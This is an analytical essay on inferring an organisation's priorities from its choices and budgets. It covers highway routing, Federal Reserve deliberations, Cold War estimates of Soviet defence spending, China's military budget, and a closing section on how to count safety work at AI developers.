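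A model can mislead when it leaves out something the agency considered. For a seven-mile stretch of Route 39 in Orange County, the State Highway Engineer recommended the line that destroyed the most homes but no industry. In a model that included only costs, homes and industry, this choice would look like evidence that the agency cared little about homes. According to Legarra and Lammers, the engineer recommended the line because the five cities affected could not agree, and it spread the loss of homes and tax revenue most evenly among them. The commission adopted it in October 1968 on a split vote, which Legarra and Lammers called extremely unusual. To avoid misreading the decision, a researcher would have to think of adding a term for how evenly each line spread the losses.

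A study of an agency's final choices can also miss the priorities that shaped its list of alternatives. The Division's first studies for Laguna Beach, a coastal town, included only lines near the ocean. It agreed to study a line two or more miles inland partly because a residents' group urged it to, and that line was chosen. A model of the final choice would treat the inland line as just one option, although the decision to consider it may have mattered most.

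### Later studies of roads and railways

*The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities* (Fridstrom and Elvik, 1997) uses rankings of road projects by regional road officials in Norway. Rankings contain more information than single choices. A ranking of five projects is equivalent to four choices in a row: the best of five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. Fridstrom and Elvik estimated that costs and benefits had a statistically significant but only marginal influence on the rankings. At the national level, *Why don't cost-benefit results count for more?* (2016) reports almost no correlation between a project's benefit-cost ratio and its chance of entering the National Transport Plan.

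The government may have cared about value for money but also wanted something that conflicted with it. *Explaining low economic return on road investments* (Halse and Fridstrøm, 2019) studied 267 candidate projects for the 2010 plan and 220 for the 2014 plan. Projects far from the largest cities or in difficult terrain tended to have lower returns, so a government that wants good roads in such places has to accept lower returns. While the 2014 plan was being prepared, the transport agencies proposed spending the most in the areas where the least central fifth of the population lived. Building every project with a positive net benefit would have favoured somewhat more central areas.

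Another possibility is that politicians were using highway spending to win rural votes, since several rural districts have more seats in parliament than their share of votes would justify. An electoral reform in 1989 made these districts no more decisive than others for the national result. Halse and Fridstrøm note that the districts received less highway investment afterwards, which suggests that some of the earlier spending was meant to win seats, since concern for remote regions would not by itself explain the drop.

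A single decision can sometimes reveal an agency's priorities if researchers can work out what the alternatives would have done. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) studied California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in a 2008 referendum. Support was higher in neighbourhoods where their model projected larger economic gains. They compared the proposed network with other possible designs and inferred that the planners had placed a high value on political support. This inference depends heavily on the model, because if its estimates of who would have gained from a different network are wrong, so are its estimates of what the planners gave up.

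### Estimating what the Federal Reserve wants

The US Federal Reserve allows a better check on these inferences, because it publishes transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after about five years. Seven governors in Washington and the 12 presidents of the regional Reserve Banks take part in the discussions of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), but only 12 of these 19 people vote at any one time. The committee meets eight times a year to set a target for the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Since 1977 the law has required it to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices.

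Economists try to infer how it weighs these aims by estimating a reaction function, such as

r_t = ρ·r_(t−1) + (1−ρ)·(c + a·π_t + b·y_t).

Here r_t is the interest rate, π_t is inflation, and y_t is the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain. Output often stands in for employment because the two usually move together. ρ accounts for the committee's habit of changing the rate gradually. If a is 1.5, the committee eventually raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points when inflation rises by one point.

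It's tempting to treat a and b as the committee's weights on inflation and employment, but they also depend on how it thinks the economy works. Suppose that the committee wants to minimise π² + λy², where π is now the distance of inflation from its target and λ is the weight on output. Suppose also that π = s + k·y, where s is a shock, such as a rise in the price of oil, and k is how much inflation falls for each point of output the committee sacrifices. It then does best by choosing

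y = −k·s / (k² + λ).

If outsiders see the committee give up half a point of output for every point of shock, λ could be 0.36, 0.75 or 1, depending on whether the committee believes k is 0.2, 0.5 or 1. Very different priorities can therefore lead to the same decision.

Estimates also vary with the researcher's data. Statisticians revise output figures for years, so a model that uses today's figures may assume the committee reacted to numbers it never saw. Estimates can also be skewed when the researcher and the committee disagree about how low unemployment can safely go. If unemployment is 5%, a committee that thinks it can't safely stay below 6% has a reason to raise interest rates. A researcher who thinks 4% is sustainable would see that rate rise as a sign that the committee cared little about jobs.

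Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, used the transcripts to separate members' aims from their beliefs. Research assistants read the records of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990 and noted the rate each member wanted and the reasons they gave. The researchers made the final classifications. In June 1976, for instance, Paul Volcker wanted to encourage business investment but was wary of inflation, so the team recorded one argument for lower rates and one for higher.

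Differences in how members responded to the same staff forecasts, which the team tested first, explained little of their disagreement. The reasons members gave explained much more. "Hawks", who usually want higher rates, and "doves", who usually want lower ones, seem to have differed mainly in their beliefs, particularly about how low unemployment could go and what interest rate was normal. Their disagreement has often been attributed to how much they dislike inflation compared with unemployment, but once Howes and colleagues held members' reasons and expectations constant, the two groups responded similarly to inflation and output.

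Some of this may reflect how people argue. A member who hates inflation will probably predict more of it, because a forecast is more likely to persuade colleagues than a statement of taste. Members at these meetings didn't expect outsiders to read their words, so they had little reason to perform for the public, but they still wanted to win the argument. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who infers values from interest rates alone.

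Howes and colleagues found that the committee's decision moved almost one-for-one with the chair's preferred rate, and much less with any other member's. An estimate of the committee's priorities may therefore largely reflect the chair's, and we should expect it to change when the chair does. But a chair who knows what the other members will accept may adjust the proposal before making it, which would make the chair look more powerful than they are.

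### Votes and voiced disagreement

Before the transcripts come out, outsiders can see who voted against the committee's decision. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared these votes with what members said at the same meetings between 1989 and 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. Greenspan proposed an interest rate and a "bias", a statement of which way the rate was more likely to move next, and the other members then responded. The table gives Meade's corrected figures.

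| | Non-voting members | Voting members |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced disagreement with the proposed rate | 19.3% | 11.8% |
| Voiced disagreement with the proposed bias | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| Dissented in the official vote | – | 7.5% |

So voting members sometimes argued for one policy and voted for another. But the gap between voiced disagreement and official dissent is much smaller than Meade first reported. The original article put voiced disagreement over the rate at 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters, and readers who know only that version will think the votes concealed nearly three-quarters of the disagreement. With the corrected figures, the official dissent rate is almost two-thirds of the voiced rate. Meade maintains that the substantive conclusions stand, and the direction of the finding certainly does. The comparison may understate the gap, because the official vote covered the rate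 and the bias together, and members disagreed about the bias more often than about the rate.

Meade suggested several reasons for the silence. Members may have dissented only when they strongly disagreed, or feared that many dissents would weaken the institution. They may also have felt that they should support the chair, who had to defend the decision before Congress. Howes and colleagues found in the earlier transcripts that after members dissented, their preferences had less influence on later decisions, and that the effect grew with each further dissent. Members may therefore have had good reason to vote for a rate they disliked, to keep their influence over later ones.

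In the 1966–1990 transcripts, the chair's identity predicted dissent better than the gap between a member's preferred interest rate and the committee's decision. If dissents become rarer under a new chair, the members may agree more, or they may just expect worse consequences from dissenting. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) similarly reports that members at many meetings proposed two, three or more different policies, although formal dissents were rare.

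### When members learned that outsiders would read their words

Fed staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They later recorded over the tapes but kept typed transcripts. Most members thought the recordings had been erased and learned of the transcripts only in October 1993, when Representative Henry B. Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could reasonably assume that future ones would be published too.

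Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Economic theory predicts this conformity effect, because people who are unsure of their ability would rather not be the only one who is wrong. It also predicts a discipline effect, in which members prepare more carefully because outsiders can judge their work.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for both effects in 149 meetings from August 1987 to January 2006. They counted features such as questions, numbers and interjections, and used latent Dirichlet allocation to measure what members talked about. This method treats a topic as a list of words with a probability for each, and a statement as a mixture of topics. If a statement is 70% about a topic in which "prices" makes up 4% of the words, and 30% about one in which it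 makes up 1%, then "prices" should make up about 3.1% of that statement. The algorithm searches for topics and mixtures that make the words in the transcripts likely, without being given the topics in advance.

After November 1993 the meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more quantitative. Publication may not have caused this, since the economy was changing too and members talk differently in a boom than in a recession. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with more and less experience of monetary policy. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from a published record, because outsiders know less about their ability. Suppose that newcomers' interjections fell from 10 per meeting to 6, and veterans' from 10 to 8. A change in the economy could explain the shared drop of 2, so Hansen and colleagues would attribute only the newcomers' additional drop of 2 to publication.

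The results differed between the two main parts of the meeting. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans, which fits the discipline effect. In the discussion of interest rate policy, where members react to the chair's proposal, newcomers interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which fits the conformity effect.

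Hansen and colleagues then asked whether discipline or conformity mattered more. They scored members' influence by how far their topics carried over into what colleagues said later, using a method similar to the algorithm Google used to rank web pages. Newcomers had more influence after 1993, especially on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues took this as evidence that newcomers' remarks contained more information, and concluded that discipline was at least as important as conformity. I think the evidence for each effect is stronger than the evidence for this comparison, because a colleague may pick up a topic without learning anything from it.

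Publication may also have moved some arguments out of the meetings. Members of the Board of Governors work in the same buildings as the chair, who used to visit them individually before meetings. Regional presidents have fewer chances to talk to the chair informally, so Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis with the presidents alone. The results were stronger, which makes it unlikely that private conversations among the governors explain them.

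Publishing the transcripts gave outsiders better evidence about old decisions but made some of the evidence about new ones worse. This is related to Goodhart's law, although the change was in what members said and not necessarily in the interest rates they set. It also affects Meade's figures, because nearly half of the study period came after members learned about the transcripts. Some may have disagreed with Greenspan without saying so, in which case even the rate of voiced disagreement is too low.

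### What the data must contain

A statistical study first needs enough decisions to distinguish a preference from chance. If an agency chooses the route that spares more homes in 6 out of 10 cases, chance could easily shift that share by about 15 percentage points either way, so the agency may have no preference at all. With 60 out of 100 cases, the figure falls to about 5 points. A model with a dozen considerations requires many more decisions than a model with two.

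Decisions that depend on each other provide less evidence of an agency's priorities than the same number of independent decisions. Legarra and Lammers described the problem of "pointing the route", in which choosing one stretch of freeway limits where the next can go. Ten stretches of the same freeway may therefore provide little more evidence than one or two separate choices. The committee's interest-rate decisions also depend on each other, because each starts from the rate it set last time.

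The alternatives must also involve a trade-off. If the cheapest route always runs through empty farmland, the agency can save both money and homes, and its choices won't show how it weighs one against the other, no matter how many are studied. The most useful cases are those where the cheaper route destroys more homes, by amounts that vary from case to case.

Finally, researchers need to know what the agency turned down. Outsiders can usually see the road an agency built or the product a company released, but rejected options often survive only in internal papers. Even with the transcripts, Howes and colleagues had to start with the 1966 meetings, because the documents setting out the committee's options were unavailable for earlier ones.

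## Reconstructing secret military budgets

The studies of roads and interest rates began with decisions that outsiders could see, but the Soviet Union kept even the amounts it spent on defence secret. It published a single defence figure each year, with no breakdown, and that figure stayed between 17 and 18 billion roubles throughout the 1970s and early 1980s while the armed forces grew. Harrison (2003) calculates in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* that the official figure for 1980 was only 2.8% of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the economy produced.

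The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted the real figure for Soviet military spending partly as a guide to priorities. Noren recalls in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that the first head of the agency's economic research office argued in 1951 that what potential enemies did with their economies was likely to reveal their intentions. The agency's analysts had to estimate the Soviet military budget themselves before they could infer anything from it.

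### Counting the forces and pricing them

The CIA used the building-block method, which estimates a hidden budget by counting physical items and multiplying the counts by estimated prices. Its analysts first listed what the Soviet forces had and what they acquired each year, such as soldiers, new tanks and missile sites. They then estimated what it would cost to produce and man the same force in the United States, and to operate it as the Soviets did. They costed Soviet conscripts, who earned very little, at American rates of pay.

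Next they converted the dollar costs into roubles. They used an item's rouble price where they knew it, and otherwise multiplied its dollar cost by an estimated ratio for that type of goods. Finally they compared the total with Soviet GNP, which they also had to estimate because the Soviet accounts left out many services.

Suppose that analysts count 1,000 new Soviet tanks and estimate that an American factory would charge $500,000 for each, or $500 million in total. If they believe that half a rouble buys as much tank production in the Soviet Union as a dollar does in America, the tanks cost 250 million roubles. They do the same for everything else the military spends money on. If the total is 25 billion roubles and the economy produces 400 billion, the military takes 6.25% of output.

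Counting was the strongest part of the method, because satellites could photograph missile silos and shipyards. Becker's *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (1980) pointed out that satellites could not photograph the inside of a factory or estimate a price. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1966-76* (1977) expressed most confidence in its dollar figures for weapons and construction, and much less in those for research. It said the dollar total was unlikely to be wrong by more than 15%, but admitted that this margin was a subjective judgment.

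The conversion to roubles was weaker because Moscow did not publish weapons prices, so the analysts mostly took their ratios from civilian goods that used similar technology. According to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), a Business Week article, the ratios used in the mid-1970s were still based on Soviet prices from 1955, which the agency had updated for two decades with estimates of inflation. If the arms industry had become less efficient than the civilian factories in the comparison, the ratios would understate the rouble cost of every weapon on the list.

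### Working outward from the official budget

European governments preferred to start from the published figure and add what they thought it left out. NATO's *Western Estimates of Defence Expenditure in Communist Countries* (1968) compares their results with the American ones. The official Soviet defence budget for 1967 was 14.5 billion roubles. The European experts assumed that it covered pay, operating costs and most new weapons, and then added items such as internal security troops, strategic stockpiles and most military research. Their totals ranged from 8% to 11.5% of GNP. The American building-block estimate was 20.5 billion roubles in 1955 prices, or about 9% of GNP.

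This method doesn't require spies, but it does require knowing how the other government keeps its books. The official Soviet defence budget rose by 15% in 1968. NATO's experts thought the real increase was only about half as large, because Moscow had begun to charge the defence ministry for subsidies that it used to pay to arms factories from another fund. An analyst who didn't know about this change might have taken the full 15% as a sign that the military had become a higher priority.

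William T. Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of the agency's main critics, used published statistics in another way. He took the output of the Soviet machine-building industry, subtracted what civilian buyers received, and attributed the rest to the military. A small percentage error in either figure becomes a much larger one in the remainder. If the industry produced 100 and civilians received an estimated 80, the military's share would be 20. If civilians really received 84, the military got 16, so an error of about 5% in the civilian figure changes the military one by a fifth. Harrison cites a 1937 document in which Soviet officials discussed the danger that published figures would let outsiders do this subtraction.

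The American and European methods gave roughly the same result for 1967, but both were weak because neither group knew what the Soviet state actually paid for its weapons.

### The 1976 revision

In March 1975 the CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending* (1975) put military and space spending at about 28 billion roubles for the previous year, with growth of about 3% a year since 1960. Fourteen months later the agency announced that Soviet defence had cost 50 to 55 billion roubles in 1975, about twice its earlier estimate. It also gave figures on a broader definition that the Soviets themselves might use. Noren sets these beside the comparable estimates from a year earlier:

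| | Earlier estimate | May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1975, broad definition, 1970 prices | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion roubles |
| Annual growth, 1970–75 | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP | under 8% | 11–13% |

Business Week reported that one analyst from the CIA and one from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) searched for secret Soviet assessments of defence costs, and found evidence that the CIA's figure for 1970 was about half what it should have been. The CIA said it was already revising its prices and would have reached the new estimate anyway, but its critics didn't believe this.

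The CIA attributed about 90% of the increase to a better understanding of rouble prices and costs, and the rest to larger programmes. Business Week gives the 1975 total, on the narrower definition, as 27.5 billion roubles before the revision and 52.5 billion after it. On the CIA's split, about 22.5 billion of the extra 25 billion came from revised prices and costs, and only 2.5 billion from forces that the analysts had previously missed.

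The tank example shows how the estimated burden could rise while the forces stayed the same. If each dollar's worth of tank costs one rouble instead of half a rouble, the 1,000 tanks cost 500 million roubles instead of 250 million. The number of tanks and the danger they pose to NATO are unchanged, but the Soviet economy has to give up twice as many other goods to build them. Edward Proctor, a senior CIA official, told Congress that the Soviet arms industry was about half as efficient as the agency had thought.

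People drew different conclusions from the new figures. According to Becker, hawkish critics of the CIA took them as fresh proof that Moscow was determined to achieve military superiority. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, thought they showed that the Soviet Union could not expand its forces much further without putting its people under intolerable strain. The two readings are compatible, because a government can care a great deal about its army and also be close to the limit of what it can afford.

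*The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (CIA, 1975), written a year before the revision, judged that Soviet leaders did not act as though cost was a major factor in their military decisions. The revision suggested that they had been paying twice as much as the agency had thought, but this is stronger evidence of their priorities only if they knew the true cost.

### The dispute over weapons procurement

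Critics also doubted that prices could explain so much of the change. Business Week broke down the old and new estimates for 1975 by category. The figures here for weapons and construction are the totals minus the other categories.

| Billion roubles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Troop pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Maintenance, replacement and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 |
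| Weapons procurement and construction | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 |

If the arms industry was half as efficient as the CIA had believed, the cost of weapons and construction should have doubled to 11 billion roubles, but it nearly quadrupled. Inefficiency could explain the whole rise only if the industry was just a quarter as efficient as the CIA had thought. That would have made Soviet arms factories about half as efficient as civilian ones, which nobody believed, because the arms industry had priority for the country's best resources. The critics suspected that the agency had also undercounted Soviet weapons or underrated their quality. Soviet equipment that Israel captured in the 1973 war had turned out to be more sophisticated than expected.

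The CIA replied that its errors were concentrated in the most advanced weapons, where Soviet industry had fallen furthest behind. Steven Rosefielde, an economist at the University of North Carolina, agreed that the errors were probably worst there but thought much of the increase was still unexplained.

The critics' comparison seems to combine two revisions. In 1974 the CIA's director, William Colby, told Congress that military investment (weapons and construction) had fallen to about 20% of Soviet defence spending, and 20% of 27.5 billion roubles is 5.5 billion. The agency's report of March 1975 put the share at slightly over 40%, or a little more than 11 billion. The estimate then roughly doubled to 21 billion in 1976, as Proctor's explanation would predict. Inefficiency doesn't explain the earlier rise from about 5.5 billion to 11 billion, which followed a joint review by the CIA and the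 DIA. According to Business Week, that review appears to have raised the assumed quantity or quality of Soviet weapons while trimming other costs. Colby's figures and those of 1975 may not have covered exactly the same items, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the CIA was probably right about its 1976 revision and that the critics were right that something else had changed too.

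### Comparing two armies in two currencies

The revision hardly affected the CIA's dollar estimates, the figures politicians usually quoted when comparing the superpowers. In dollars, Soviet defence activities in 1976 came to about $118 billion against $84 billion for the United States, a Soviet lead of 40%. This comparison had a different flaw, which economists call the index-number problem.

Suppose that country A has 2 soldiers and 4 missiles, and country B has 4 soldiers and 2 missiles. In A, a soldier costs 3 and a missile costs 1. At these prices, A's forces cost 2×3 + 4×1 = 10 and B's cost 4×3 + 2×1 = 14, so B's military looks 40% larger. In B, a soldier costs 1 and a missile costs 3. At these prices, A's forces cost 2×1 + 4×3 = 14 and B's cost 4×1 + 2×3 = 10, so A's military looks 40% larger. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because each country buys more of what is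 cheap at home, which makes its forces look expensive at the other country's prices.

A common compromise is to take the geometric mean of the two ratios. In the example this is the square root of 14/10 × 10/14, or 1, so the two comparisons cancel out. In the Soviet case, the CIA estimated that the Soviet effort was still about 25% larger than the American one when it priced both in roubles, so on its numbers the Soviet lead did not depend on the choice of currency. The geometric mean of 1.40 and 1.25 is about 1.32.

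Becker thought that a more detailed calculation in roubles would reduce the lead further. The United States had weapons that Soviet industry could not have built at any reasonable cost, so they had no meaningful rouble price. An analyst can substitute the nearest Soviet equivalent, but then the comparison is no longer between the forces the two countries actually had. American officials showed little interest in solving this problem. An Air Force intelligence chief wrote in 1976 that rouble comparisons meant little to American planners because "we don't spend rubles".

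Rouble estimates are a better guide to Soviet priorities than dollar estimates, because Soviet leaders made their choices at Soviet prices. Side B in the example spends 4 of its 10 units on soldiers, or 40%. At A's prices, soldiers appear to take 12 out of 14, or 86%, so an analyst on side A might overestimate how much B prioritises manpower. The real estimates differed in the same direction. Manpower accounted for about 40% of the dollar cost of Soviet defence over 1966–76, whereas troop pay, food and personal equipment made up only 20% of the revised rouble total for 1975. The categories don't match exactly, but much of the difference must come from valuing Soviet conscripts at American wages.

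### A slowdown that analysts missed

After 1976 the CIA made the opposite error, overestimating growth in Soviet defense spending. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects*, which covers the years to 1977, reported that spending was still growing at 4 to 5% a year. The agency kept this estimate for several years. In April 1981, after a study that drew on more than 40 research projects, it concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to support all the weapons under development. When analysts looked again in 1982, they found that procurement had been level since about 1975 and that total growth had slowed a lot.

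The CIA published the new finding in 1983. Noren recalls strong resistance to it from senior people in the CIA and the Defense Department, while President Reagan's own military build-up was gathering pace. The analysts had earlier made the understandable mistake of treating plans almost as purchases. A list of weapons under development shows what a government would like to buy, but a programme can run late or produce fewer weapons than planned.

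The DIA agreed only in part. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* describes a 1986 joint report in which both agencies accepted that total spending had grown by about 2% a year since 1974, half the earlier rate. For weapons procurement from 1982 to 1984, the CIA estimated growth of about 1% a year and the DIA 3 to 4%. The DIA counted 350 major weapons systems, while the CIA tried to cover all procurement. Both estimates could have been right if, for example, the major systems made up half of procurement and grew by 4% while the rest shrank by 2%, which would give total growth of 1%.

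Senator William Proxmire asked how the Soviet Union could have become so much stronger during a virtual freeze on procurement. The freeze was on the amount it bought each year, so its stock of weapons could still grow. The CIA calculated that Soviet forces acquired more than 15,000 tanks and 5,000 fighter aircraft between 1976 and 1983. An army that buys 2,000 tanks every year has zero growth in procurement, but it has 16,000 more tanks after eight years if it doesn't scrap any.

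Soviet priorities are hard to infer from the plateau. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, suggested that Soviet leaders may have thought the threat manageable and the existing level of procurement sufficient. In its 1983 papers, the agency also mentioned technical delays and shortages of energy and raw materials. If these caused the plateau, the leaders may have wanted more weapons than they got. According to a later draft, which the CIA never issued, the leaders had most likely written the slowdown into their five-year plans. Noren still lists the question among those for historians to answer.

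### What Soviet records and officials revealed

In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government gave a new figure for that year's defence spending, 77.3 billion roubles. On the same basis, spending in 1980 had been 48.9 billion roubles, almost three times the amount published at the time. Iurii Masliukov, a former head of the state planning agency, and Evgenii Glubokov, a former defence-industry official, later explained that officials had hidden weapons purchases and military research under the heading for developing the national economy, so the defence budget covered mainly the running costs of the armed forces. The European experts who assumed in 1968 that it included most new weapons were therefore probably wrong.

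Masliukov and Glubokov connected the false figures with Soviet proposals for mutual cuts in military budgets from 1963 onwards. Harrison notes that their own numbers contradict this date. They put spending in 1960 at 15.3 billion roubles, when the published budget was 9.3 billion, and a gap that large must have taken some years to develop.

Harrison collects the rival estimates for 1980, including those from the two American intelligence agencies, Lee, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Dmitri Steinberg, a scholar who reconstructed hidden flows in the Soviet national accounts.

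| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget, as published then | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Official budget, on the 1989 basis | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |

The CIA's estimates, apparently far too low before 1976, now looked nearly twice too high. Noel Firth and James Noren, who wrote the main history of the estimates, continued to defend them, and there are good reasons to think that the 1989 figures were incomplete. The state subsidised arms factories and their suppliers, so the military bought at artificially low prices. Harrison cites an estimate that a rouble spent by the defence ministry bought three to four times as much machinery as a rouble spent by civilian buyers. Steinberg asked statisticians and former defence-industry managers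 in Moscow about these hidden costs in 1990 and 1991. Even after including everything he could find, he could not raise the 1989 total above 133 billion roubles.

That upper limit is about 1.7 times the official figure for 1989. If hidden costs were proportionally as large in 1980, that year's total would have been at most about 84 billion roubles. This extrapolation is crude because prices and subsidies changed during the decade, but the result is much closer to the CIA's 94 billion than to the 48.9 billion that Moscow admitted.

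One document puts Soviet defence spending in 1980 much higher, at 165.6 billion roubles. The economist Peter Wiles received it in 1991 or 1992, as an unsolicited photocopy of what appeared to be a secret Soviet report from January 1981. Harrison, who published the contents after Wiles's death, scored the document for authenticity on four tests and gave it 21 points out of 40, about what one would get by tossing a coin. Some of its numbers are suspiciously neat for a real budget. Over five years, upkeep of the armed forces takes exactly 40% of the total, weapons 25%, and research and construction 10% each. Harrison favours the explanation that the defence ministry refused to give the report's compilers exact figures and offered them rough percentages.

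If so, the compilers were in much the same position as the CIA. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that only two or three people had access to data on the military-industrial complex, and that even members of the Politburo, the party's top committee, did not. A military source said four people knew the true scale of funding: the party leader, the head of government, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff.

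Even those four would have seen totals that subsidies kept too low, so perhaps nobody in Moscow knew what the armed forces cost the economy. This makes the size of the burden weaker evidence of the leaders' priorities. A leader who thinks a missile costs 1 million roubles, when it uses up resources worth 3 million, may order more missiles than he would if he knew the full cost. An outsider who correctly estimated the cost at 3 million would then overestimate how much the leader valued missiles.

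### Estimating China's defence budget

Beaver (2024) argues in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* that the debate over China's military spending closely mirrors the Soviet one, and that the US government should train a new generation of economic analysts to estimate it. China's official defence budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion at the market exchange rate. Careful studies have put actual spending 27 to 33% higher, which would be roughly $295 to $309 billion. In 2023 Senator Dan Sullivan said actual spending was probably close to $700 billion.

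*Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) traces the highest estimates to two mistakes. Some analysts add items that China leaves out of its defence budget, such as the coast guard, without adding the same items for the United States. A 2020 study from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, subtracted research and development spending from the American budget but added China's to the Chinese one. Fravel and colleagues estimate that such off-budget items make up about 30% of defence spending in China and 31 to 36% in the United States.

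The other mistake is to convert spending on military equipment at a purchasing-power rate for the whole economy. A yuan generally buys more in China than its dollar equivalent buys in America, but it buys less machinery and equipment. In 2017 the market rate was about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. According to the World Bank's price surveys, it took 4.2 yuan to buy what a dollar bought in America across the whole economy, and 9.3 yuan for machinery and equipment. If China spends 100 billion yuan on equipment, that is about $15 billion at the market rate, $24 billion at the economy-wide rate and $11 billion at the equipment rate. An analyst who uses the economy-wide rate for fighter aircraft therefore gets a cost more than twice as high as with the equipment rate.

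Wages produce an even larger discrepancy. A 2019 study by the economist Peter Robertson used a rate of 1.2 yuan to the dollar for military labour. At that rate, a Chinese sergeant's monthly salary of about 7,300 yuan would be worth about $6,100, but an American sergeant with similar experience earns about $2,730. Fravel and colleagues compare the two salaries directly and get a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar.

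Fravel and colleagues estimate China's total military spending for 2024 at $471 billion, about 36% of comparable American spending of $1.3 trillion. If off-budget items are 30% of the total before adjusting for purchasing power, they raise the official $232 billion to about $330 billion, and the purchasing power adjustment accounts for most of the rest. The rate used to convert equipment spending is questionable because it covers machinery in general, much of which China imports. It may understate what China's spending on warships buys, since China has the world's largest shipbuilding industry. Fravel and colleagues present their total as one point in a plausible range. In *China Defense Spending Estimate Method* (2024), an appendix from that August, they switched to newer World Bank prices.

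Later estimates still differ. In December 2024 the Pentagon put China's military spending for the year at $330 to $450 billion. SIPRI's estimate, published in April 2025, was $314 billion. SIPRI converts at market exchange rates, which partly explains why its figure differs from that of Fravel and colleagues. China's official budget for 2025 rose by 7.2% to about 1.78 trillion yuan.

Most of this dispute is irrelevant to how China's leaders weigh defence against other aims, because they collect and spend yuan. The choice of purchasing-power rate can add hundreds of billions of dollars to the estimate, but it doesn't change the share of output that goes to the military. China's economy produced about 135 trillion yuan in 2024, so the official budget was about 1.2% of output. With off-budget items at 30% of the total, the share was about 1.8%.

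### The American intelligence budget

The United States also keeps some budgets secret, and in one case a leak made it possible to check outsiders' guesses. In August 2013 The Washington Post published parts of that year's intelligence budget request, which Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had copied. The total of $52.6 billion was no great surprise, because the government had disclosed annual totals since 2007, but it had not disclosed how the agencies divided the money.

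The CIA had requested $14.7 billion, the NSA $10.8 billion and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, $10.3 billion. The Post reported that the CIA's figure was far above outside estimates. Many people had assumed that the NSA, with its huge eavesdropping operations, cost the most.

An outsider could have made the same mistake by reasoning carefully from the best evidence available. In 1994 a congressional subcommittee accidentally published figures that put the CIA's share of the national intelligence request at $3.1 billion out of $16.3 billion, or 19%. Applying that percentage to the 2013 total gives $10 billion, which is almost a third too low. The old share was a poor guide to how additional money would be divided, because the CIA accounted for about 32% of the increase between the two requests. After the September 2001 attacks, it had taken on drone strikes and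 a much larger paramilitary role, and outsiders knew about both long before they saw the budget.

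## What counts as safety work at an AI developer

Analysts of China's defence budget get a different total depending on whether they include the coast guard. Analysts of AI developers face the same kind of decision about a much larger part of the organisation, because they can't calculate a developer's safety share until they decide which activities count as safety work. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once their models reach a certain score on a capability index. Some companies might already meet that target under one definition of safety and miss it badly under another.

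Deciding what counts as safety work is difficult because the same work often serves both safety and capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Anthropic and other developers train a model in two stages. The first teaches it to predict text. The second, reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless.

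Suppose the second stage costs 100 units. It would cost 90 without the material on honesty and harmlessness, and 30 with only that material. Dropping safety would therefore save 10, and dropping capabilities would save 70. The remaining 20 pay for things both need, such as generating the model's practice answers. An accountant could defend any figure for safety between 10 and 30, and better bookkeeping wouldn't settle which is right.

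### Four activities under two definitions

Safety work, broadly defined, is anything that makes a model less likely to cause harm, whatever else the work does. A narrower definition includes only research that makes harm less likely and does little to make the company's models more capable or easier to sell.

Training a model to follow instructions shows most clearly how broad and narrow counts of safety work differ. After only the first stage of training, a model tends to continue a user's text instead of answering it, so few people would pay for it. But instruction training also matters for safety, because a model that misunderstands its instructions can do damage, and one that ignores them can't be told to stop. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, a page about one of the company's research teams, the team trains its assistant Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest and works on Claude's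 ideal persona. A broad count would include the whole team, while a narrow one would leave out instruction training and probably most of the persona work.

Interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its answers internally, usually counts as safety under both definitions. But an analyst using the narrow definition would have to exclude a project if engineers mainly used its results to make training more efficient.

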